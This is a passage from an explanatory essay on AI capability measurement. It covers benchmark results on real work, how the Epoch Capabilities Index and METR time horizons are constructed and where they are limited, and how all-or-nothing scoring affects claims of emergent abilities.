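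Newer models have done better on parts of such projects but still finish few of them perfectly. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers AA-Briefcase, a 2026 benchmark of office projects that would last several weeks. The models have to find what they need in thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models often missed the relevant files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several documents.

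A score of 3% can understate a model's ability, because a task counts only if the model meets every requirement. A model that meets each of 20 requirements 85% of the time, independently, will meet all 20 only 4% of the time (0.85²⁰), yet its work might still save somebody days. But on 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria, which is poor performance under any scoring rule.

These results come from models that companies have since replaced. The latest comparison is by Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November 2026 on tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two models at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

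This is good evidence that leading the ECI doesn't make a model a satisfactory employee, at least at Epoch. But it comes from one organisation with its own tasks and standards, and a model can miss those standards narrowly or by a lot. An employer with simpler work might well be satisfied with the same models.

### Company records against the trend lines

AI companies have begun to publish how often their models succeed at tasks from their own staff. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares these records with benchmark estimates, using each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Naam estimates that the time horizon at 80% success is about nine minutes for Google's internal work and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. The OpenAI estimate is higher than the company's own because Naam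 allows for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools.

The benchmark estimates are roughly six hours (41 times the Google figure) and nine hours (33 times the OpenAI figure). The estimate in the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

A large part of the gap may come from measuring tasks differently. METR's benchmark times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert on the project could be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as five hours might take a company's own engineer half an hour. Even if benchmark estimates were divided by ten, they would still be about three or four times too high.

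The estimates also rest on a rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. If this rule has drifted by ten points, the estimate is off by a factor of four, which could explain the rest of the gap. Both corrections are unlikely to be this large, so some real gap between benchmarks and everyday work seems likely, but "33 times" is much too precise a figure for it.

Naam's evidence on growth is harder to dismiss. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle inside the company grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would predict. A constant difference between expert and ordinary programmers would lower all the internal figures, but it wouldn't slow their growth. Another possible explanation is that staff hand over messier tasks as the models improve, so a 15-minute task in October could be harder than one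 in June. Five months is also a short period to judge a trend by.

### When scores understate ability

Errors in an answer key can hide ability. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions that many companies use to show how advanced their models are. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close check of 99 of its physics questions, in which 16 official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would therefore score at most 84% on those questions, and anyone who set the threshold for expert physics at 90% would conclude that this physicist fell short. A score of 90% would be more suspicious, because a model could reach it only by reproducing some of the errors, perhaps after seeing the answer key. The check covered only text questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the exam.

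Ceiling effects hide any ability beyond what a benchmark can measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, and says that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. The benchmark has almost no room left to reflect that achievement. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

Combining many benchmarks on one scale, as the ECI does, delays the point at which models reach the maximum score, but it shows little more about what a model has achieved. Lee breaks down GPT-6 Astra's results in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The model's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but only four points above its overall score of 166. It scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. An observer who saw only these figures would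 learn that the model was somewhat better at mathematics than at other things.

Meanwhile, mathematicians had seen solutions to problems that nobody had been able to solve. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Lee's breakdown gives one model's scores at one time, so it can't show whether mathematics scores rose faster as those problems were solved. It does show that a reader can learn very little about what a model has become able to do from a difference of a few points on the scale.

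The change in programming is similar, but the evidence is weaker. Naam says ECI scores have risen steadily for years. Yet by METR's second trial, some developers who had once been trying out AI no longer wanted to do certain tasks without it. A tool can become good enough to depend on without a jump in its scores, so anyone who waited for one could have missed the change. But the developers' preference doesn't prove that AI had made them much faster, since those in the first trial also believed it was helping them while it slowed them down.

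### Which error is more likely?

The evidence that scores overstate ability is broader. Software maintainers, bankers, a panel judging freelance work and the staff of Epoch AI all found that models, including some with excellent benchmark results, fell short on whole pieces of work. Each study has weaknesses, but they differ from study to study. The studies mostly tested whether a model can produce finished work by itself, so someone who wants an assistant and is prepared to correct its mistakes could reasonably be more optimistic.

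Scores understate ability less often, and usually on the hardest tasks that models can do. One reason is that mathematical research requires much less consistency than office work. A model with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent try has a 95% chance of proving it at least once in 300 tries. A proof checker can reject the failed attempts, so they waste only computer time. But a model that gets each step of an office task right 97% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 5% of the time if nobody corrects its errors along the way.

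A benchmark that gives one mark per question on a single try would put the first model at 1% and the second at 97%. Judging by these scores, someone hoping to prove the theorem would wrongly conclude that the first model can't do it, and an employer who wants the office task done without supervision would wrongly conclude that the second model is ready.

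## Do the numbers show how much capability has grown?

A score can rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are. For example, two well-known graphs give different impressions of how fast the same AI models have improved. On the ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one number, the best models' scores have risen in a nearly straight line for years, which suggests steady improvement. On METR's graph of time horizons, the line curves upward more and more steeply, which suggests rapidly accelerating improvement.

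Lewis argues that the two graphs are essentially one picture drawn with different vertical axes. When the ECI was new, Epoch AI noticed that five extra points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 has a horizon of two hours, and each of the next three models gains five points:

| ECI | 150 | 155 | 160 | 165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time horizon** | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |

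The three steps are equal in the top row, but in the bottom row each step adds as much as all earlier progress combined. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing how each scale's units are defined.

### How the ECI gets its units

Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

$$\text{score} = \text{logistic}\big(a(C - D)\big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

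C is the capability of the model and D is the difficulty of the benchmark. The slope, a, describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. With a slope of 1 it gives these scores:

| Capability minus difficulty | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

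A rise in score from 27% to 50% is therefore one unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% is three. A further rise of seven percentage points, from 88% to 95%, is another unit.

Epoch knows only the scores, so it estimates the values of C, D and a that fit them best. This lets it compare models that have no informative benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%, which puts the newer one two units ahead. On a much harder benchmark, the old model scores only about 5%, the newer one 27% and the latest model 50%. The latest model is then one unit ahead of the newer one and three ahead of the old one. The index links 41 benchmarks in this way.

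The zero point and unit size of Epoch's scale are arbitrary. Epoch currently sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version. It therefore makes no sense to call a model that scores 165 "10% more capable" than one that scores 150.

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that this equality comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch chose because it is the usual one, and that other curves can fit the scores just as well. A common alternative, 1 − exp(−exp(x)), rises slowly from 0% and approaches 100% quickly. On this curve, an advance from 50% to 88% is only 1.4 times as large as one from 27% to 50%, instead of twice as large as on the logistic curve.

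Lewis thinks this matters mainly for fine comparisons between models. The broad picture hardly depends on the steps, since ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks. He worries more about changes in the benchmarks. If AI progress were slowing down while designers wrote tests that separated the latest models ever more finely, scores could keep rising at the same rate. The formula is supposed to account for this by giving the newer tests a steeper slope. But this method can distinguish slower progress from sharper tests only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, and real benchmarks fit that shape unevenly. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

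Analysts also have to decide what goes into the calculation. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a rival version of Epoch's index that uses a larger set of benchmarks, leaves out eight that people find easy, and treats each setting of a model's thinking effort as a separate model. Its values differ from Epoch's. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the original index's method as an early attempt.

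### Michell's challenge

Psychologists had the same problem with IQ. In the classical method, testers rank people by their total scores and then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal because testers built the scale that way, not because anyone measured equal differences in intelligence.

Joel Michell argues that psychologists should have tested whether intelligence is a quantity before assigning numbers to it. Length is a quantity because lengths add up, so two short rods laid end to end can match a long one. Whether intelligence has a similar structure is a question of fact. If people differ only in their order, the steps between them have no true size for more data to reveal.

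Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that a well-fitting statistical model tests the assumption indirectly. That is a reasonable defence of some psychological tests, but it helps the ECI less, because if curves that imply different steps fit the benchmark scores about equally well, the fit can't show which steps are real.

A stricter method, the Rasch model, requires all questions to have the same slope. An extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor (about 2.7) on every question. Lewis thinks somebody could perhaps assemble a set of AI benchmarks that meets this condition. The unit would then have a definite meaning in terms of the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, but how those odds relate to skill at mathematics or programming would still be unknown.

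The shape of a long-run trend in test scores can depend on how the tests are linked. Researchers who follow children's progress have to link tests written for different ages. Depending on the method they use, the same children's learning seems to speed up or slow down as they get older, and there is little evidence to decide between the methods. Epoch is attempting something similar with much less data. A human test may have hundreds of questions, each tried by thousands of people, whereas the ECI covers about 200 models, most of which have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

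### How METR measures a time horizon

Time horizons seem to offer a way to measure how much capability has grown, because minutes are a real unit with a real zero. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing task collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

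METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4) = 2). For tasks without reliable times it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

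$$P(\text{success}) = \text{logistic}\big(a(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

This is the ECI formula with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. If the "capability" in the formula rises steadily, the horizon must rise exponentially. Lewis gets nearly the same horizons with a much simpler method. Each extra six percentage points on METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so a model's horizon becomes about four times as long when its score rises from 50% to 62%.

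The result doesn't follow from algebra alone, because the formula fits well only if models' success rates fall fairly smoothly as the logarithm of human time increases. Lewis suggests that the fall is smooth because the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult who knows the times tables answers much faster than a child who has to calculate. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer one doctoral exam question that a mathematics student could answer far sooner. Few people would say that the adult and the student differ as much in mathematical ability as in the time they need.

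In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR's small, unrepresentative sample of people and its artificial tasks, which rarely penalise mistakes and never involve working with others. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work.

METR's contractors are also probably slower than experts who know the project, but if they are slower by the same factor on every task, the doubling time doesn't change. An error that varies with task length is more serious. For example, METR counts only successful attempts, so if only the best contractors finish the hardest tasks, those tasks will look shorter than they would be for a typical contractor.

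### Success half the time or four times in five

*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was four hours, according to Naam. The model had therefore passed the threshold of an eight-hour working day at a 50% success rate, but was only halfway there at 80%.

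The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model that would explain such gaps. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate then halves with each fixed increase in task length, falling to 50% after one half-life and 25% after two. Under this model, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because 0.5^0.32 = 0.8. For Claude Mythos Preview, that gives an 80% horizon of just over five hours, not far from the four that Naam reports.

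The two curves agree fairly well up to 16 hours but separate on longer tasks:

| Length of task | Logistic curve through both horizons | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 84% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 64 hours | 20% | 6% |

Ord's model predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough check against real work inside the company. In October 2026, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. From that rate, Ord's model predicts 21% for tasks of four to eight hours (0.46² = 0.21), but the agents completed 35%.

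One reason may be that tasks differ in ways other than length. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks close to its horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin flip, six attempts would all end the same way on only 3% of tasks. Each task could still have a constant failure rate if that rate were much higher for some tasks than for others, but a single half-life for the whole model looks too simple.

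People who want dependable work may need a success rate much higher than 80%. Extending the two curves for Claude Mythos Preview gives a 99% horizon of between 10 and 14 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are very similar. If so, a stricter standard would only delay the date when AI systems reach a given horizon. At one doubling every four months, growing from four hours to 16 takes about eight months.

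### One update against all earlier progress

Lewis's main example compares two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. If capability grew in proportion to the horizon, the update would have added 426 minutes' worth, more than the 293 achieved by all earlier work on AI, including the invention of the computer, the first language models and every previous Claude model.

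Lewis gives other odd comparisons that don't depend on one lucky result. By the same calculation, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Multiplying every horizon by the same correction factor would leave these comparisons unchanged.

The update looks ordinary when measured in doublings. The increase from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 from one minute to 293. By Epoch's rule of thumb, 1.3 doublings would correspond to six or seven points on the ECI.

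Lewis has doubts about his own example. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, its horizon is very uncertain, and at 80% success the update lengthened the previous horizon by only about 40%. He also allows that people's intuitions may be wrong. People perceive brightness and loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale, and they may judge ability the same way, so that real exponential growth feels like steady improvement.

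Lewis's example doesn't count against exponential growth in general. If a company's annual sales more than double in a year, they have risen more in that year than in its whole previous history, and the sales figures can still be correct. Likewise, the horizon may have grown by 426 minutes. The odd conclusion follows only if someone treats those minutes as amounts of intelligence, and the example is a good reason not to do that.

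### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Judging whether progress has sped up requires a scale with reliable steps, even more than making a single comparison does. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

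The obvious explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which AI companies train to work through a problem at length before they answer. But Lewis points out that the tests changed at the same time. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, where reasoning models do best. The new benchmarks' slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, or about twice as steep without a setting in the calculation that pulls the slopes together.

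Steady progress can look faster on a test whose scores rise more steeply with capability. Suppose capability rises by one unit a year. A model might take two years to go from 27% to 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but one year on a benchmark with a slope of 2. The ECI is meant to correct for differences in slope, but the correction depends on the assumptions about curve shapes that Lewis distrusts.

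METR's tasks also combine two kinds of work. The easiest quarter are mostly single software actions that take a person seconds or minutes, and nearly all the rest are longer projects. Progress appears to speed up just as models finish the short tasks and reach the long ones. Small improvements on each step can greatly improve success on a long project. If a project has ten steps that must all go right, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate on the whole project from 35% to 60%.

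Lewis found a sign that the two kinds of task do not fit one curve. When he altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every short task it had failed, its horizon fell by about 25%, even though its results had improved. The perfect scores on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

Lewis thinks the agreement between the ECI and time horizons may be weaker evidence of an acceleration than it seems, because the two measures share a flaw. He calls his case far from conclusive and admits that he may be seeing what he hopes to see in the mathematics benchmarks. The failure to find an acceleration on WeirdML is also only weak evidence against one. Epoch notes that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, and that the test gives models no outside tools.

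Lewis's argument casts more doubt on the comparison across 2024 than on the growth since then, which comes mostly from the longer tasks. But even the recent rate depends on which long tasks METR uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which changes a tenfold yearly increase into a seventeenfold one. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and the new trend is within the uncertainty of the old one.

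### What a longer horizon is worth

The best defence of time horizons is that they measure something people care about, even if it isn't intelligence. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might reasonably count as twice as useful. Lewis thinks this defence is sensible but helps only a little.

How much time a model saves depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a model succeeds half the time and a person needs half an hour to check the result. Handing over a two-hour task saves half an hour on average (0.5 × 2 − 0.5), and handing over a 16-hour task saves seven and a half hours (0.5 × 16 − 0.5). The horizon has grown eightfold and the saving fifteenfold. If checking instead takes a quarter as long as the task, the savings are half an hour and four hours, so they grow as fast as the horizon. If checking takes half as long as the task, neither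 task saves any time.

The benchmark is just as loosely related to measured productivity in software engineering. AI models' time horizon rose from about one hour to about five, while the effect of AI tools on developers' speed in METR's trials went from a slowdown of roughly 20% to an uncertain speed-up of about the same size.

A measure can also expose a bad forecast even if researchers don't know the true size of the measure's steps, because this requires only a fixed procedure and a prediction made in advance. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, gives an example using the time horizon, which it defends as the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. In early 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The researcher soon concluded that the forecasts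 had been much too conservative.

Different measures also broadly agree on which models are better but disagree about how good they are. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to WeirdML and gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's figure. It finds that horizons double every 4.8 months, which is slower than METR's recent rate but still exponential growth. With a threshold of 24 hours, the model would pass on WeirdML's tasks and fail on METR's, though both figures are too uncertain for either result to be reliable.

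### When the tasks run out

Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model fails. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. METR could still draw a curve for Claude Opus 4.6, but it had few tasks long enough to show where the model's success rate dropped below 50%. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the plausible range for the model's horizon was 5 to 66 hours.

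The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is more than a year of progress. The range was too wide to show whether the model had crossed a threshold of 40 hours, a typical working week. The upper end was also much further from the 12-hour estimate than the lower end was, because the collection had plenty of tasks to show that the model could do short work but very few to show what it could not do. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

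Marcus replies that the same tasks still leave plenty of room to measure improvement if systems must succeed 80% or 95% of the time, so the measure had not failed completely. That is right for anyone interested in reliability, but it doesn't help someone trying to rule out a dangerous ability, because a system that succeeds half the time may already be dangerous.

In April 2026, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced a project by METR and Epoch AI with evidence, from outside the main collection, that AI could already do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. This is compatible with a horizon of 12 or 16 hours, since the horizon averages over many kinds of task and a model can be far ahead on a few of them. But a reader who took 12 hours as the limit of what AI could do would have missed its ability to do these longer tasks.

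Longer tasks are expensive to add to a benchmark because people have to do them first to establish how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that just timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the recent rate of growth, the best models would succeed on most of those tasks within a few months of reaching a 32-hour horizon.

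METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase a year. The new tasks extend the range over which METR can see models fail, which deals with the immediate problem. But they don't change what an increase in the horizon means, so a horizon ten times longer still doesn't mean that a model is ten times more capable.

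METR also tested models on work that a computer can't easily score. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them, but they did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

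Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but a count of useful test designs can't measure how fast. Because the count has stayed at zero, a model whose designs nearly worked would score the same as one whose designs were hopeless.

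## Can the scoring rule make steady progress look sudden?

METR's count of useful test designs excludes near misses. Many benchmarks use the same all-or-nothing rule, which can make steady progress look like a long flat line followed by a steep climb.

Suppose a model has to enter 30 figures into a company's accounts and passes only if all of them are right. If it gets each figure right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it passes with probability p³⁰. Four successive models might do as follows:

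| Accuracy per figure | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Figures right, on average** | 24 | 27 | 28.5 | 29.7 |
| **Chance that all 30 are right** | 0.1% | 4% | 21% | 74% |

Marking each figure separately shows modest gains that get smaller from model to model, while marking only the whole task shows almost nothing for two models and then a large jump.

A short test makes the leap look even more abrupt. The first model passes about once in 800 attempts, so a test of 100 attempts has an 88% chance of recording no passes. The model would then get the same score as one that can't do accounts at all (a floor effect). Other scoring rules bend the curve too. ARC-AGI-3, for example, squares its efficiency score, but requiring 30 things to go right in the same attempt bends the curve much more.

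### Small gains near the ceiling

Partial credit can have the opposite effect, making a large improvement look small. If accuracy per figure rises from 98% to 99.5%, the model makes a quarter as many mistakes, and its chance of getting all 30 figures right rises from 55% to 86%. But the partial-credit score gains only 1.5 points, and many readers would conclude that progress had stalled.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s:

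$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 98% accuracy per step can complete tasks of about 34 steps half the time, and one with 99.5% can complete tasks of about 138. Each doubling of task length at that success rate takes a smaller gain in accuracy. Going from 10 steps to 20, 40 and then 80 requires accuracies of 93.3%, 96.6%, 98.3% and 99.1%.

Like Toby Ord's model of time horizons, the formula assumes a constant failure rate. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a simple task. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, was right less than half the time within 15 steps. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that decline would have taken 69 steps.

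Part of the reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier steps, models became less accurate on later steps. Reasoning models did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

Mistakes can also cluster and raise the all-or-nothing score. A model that gets every figure right on 80% of its tasks and every figure wrong on the rest has 80% accuracy per figure, but it passes 80% of the tasks instead of 0.1%. Calculating one score from the other requires knowing how the mistakes are distributed, so it is safer to measure both.

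### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On many tasks, scores had stayed near zero or at chance across several model sizes and then risen sharply. This worried safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might appear the same way.

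In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule had produced many of these jumps. They started from a well-known regularity. As models grow, their "loss", a measure of how badly they predict the next token (a word or part of one), falls smoothly. For a model of size N, they write

$$\text{loss} = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad p = e^{-\text{loss}}$$

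where c is a positive constant, α is a negative one and p is the chance of getting one token right. An answer of L tokens is then completely right with probability of about p^L, while the average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). If the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2, the chance of a perfect five-digit answer goes from 2% to 14% to 37%. The average number of wrong digits falls from 2.8 to 1.6 to 0.9, which is a much gentler change.

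Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family, which had been a leading example of emergence in arithmetic. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only a perfect answer counted, accuracy on long answers jumped as the models grew. When the same answers were scored by how many digits would have to change to correct them, the models improved smoothly with size. Quanta Magazine (2024) gives the example of 100 + 278, for which 376 is a much better answer than −9.34, although both are wrong.

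When the models answered more questions, the small ones were right slightly more often than chance, even under the strict rule, so some of the earlier zeros had come from tests that were too short. But the GPT-3 evidence can't show very well what happens between model sizes, because only four sizes were available and the biggest model was 26 times as large as the next.

Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks with many scoring rules. At most five of its 39 preferred rules showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under two rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave a mark only if the option the model rated most likely was correct. That figure would be stronger evidence if it were reported with the share of all BIG-Bench results that used those two rules, since rules that are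 used more often will show more jumps, whatever causes them.

In their last test, they created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead scored the same networks by the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off, an "ability" to rebuild images suddenly appeared. They got similar results with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly.

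These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that every jump has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some abilities might really appear abruptly.

### Jumps that remain under a smoother score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Models of different sizes began to improve at the same loss.

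On the two exams, the turning point remained after Du and colleagues switched to two smooth scores. One was the probability a model gave to the right option. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make jumps disappear in another family of models, and Du and colleagues think this was a mistake. On a four-option exam, a model that always gives option A 100% averages a Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 is not evidence of ability.

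This is a good objection, and it means that a smooth chart needs a line showing what guessing would score. But Du and colleagues found that the models improved gradually once their loss fell below 2.2, so the improvement began late but was not sudden. Forecasters still have a problem, because they can't predict from the earlier scores when improvement will begin.

A score can also rise smoothly because it leaves out the hard part of the task. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced multiple-choice scores back to the probabilities behind them. On a science test, the probability of the right answer alone rose reliably with computing power for about 90% of the questions (a correlation above 0.75). When that probability was compared with those of the wrong options, the result rose reliably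 for only about 40%. A model might raise the probability of the right option from 30% to 40% but that of a wrong one from 20% to 45%, and so get a question wrong that it used to get right. Using the Brier score did not restore the predictability. The probability of the right answer alone was the most predictable measure, but it was also the least informative about whether the model could tell right answers from wrong ones.

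Luck in training can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that failed, even when the researchers used a smooth score. The share of successful models grew gradually with size.

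Suppose a model's chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. The average over many training runs rises evenly. But a company usually trains only one large model at each size, so it may see two failures and then three successes, and conclude that the third size made the skill possible. In the experiments, a few models happened to learn the skill at sizes well below the one where most did. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that models of that size can't learn the skill.

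Zhao and colleagues partly retrained a small model 80 times and found the same two groups on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that Du and colleagues had also used. One group scored near zero because it hadn't learned to answer in the required format, while the other had mostly learned to pick a letter. Some of the reported jumps on such exams may therefore come from models learning how to take the exam rather than learning the subjects.

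The best evidence of sudden learning comes from small models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed models of five sizes through training, with ten runs at each size. In one task, the model had to notice that a sequence was repeating and continue it. The probability it gave to the right token, a smooth score, stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

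At the same point, the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it draws on, began linking each number to its earlier occurrence. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. This is strong evidence that the model itself had changed. Larger models were more likely to make this change and, on average, made it earlier.

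These models are tiny by current standards, and each skill is very narrow. An ability such as programming probably depends on thousands of such skills. If a model learns each one suddenly but at a different time, its overall ability can still improve smoothly.

A flat average can also hide a lot of change. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts the questions in six tasks by difficulty. As models grew, results on the hardest questions got worse before they got better, while results on the easiest ones improved, slipped, and then improved again. Opposite changes like these can cancel out, keeping the average flat until it seems to rise suddenly.

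Current evidence suggests that both sides of the dispute were partly right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all of the reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in smooth scores and in models' internal representations. It says researchers still don't know which changes in behaviour come from a real change inside the model.

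### When a partly correct result is useless

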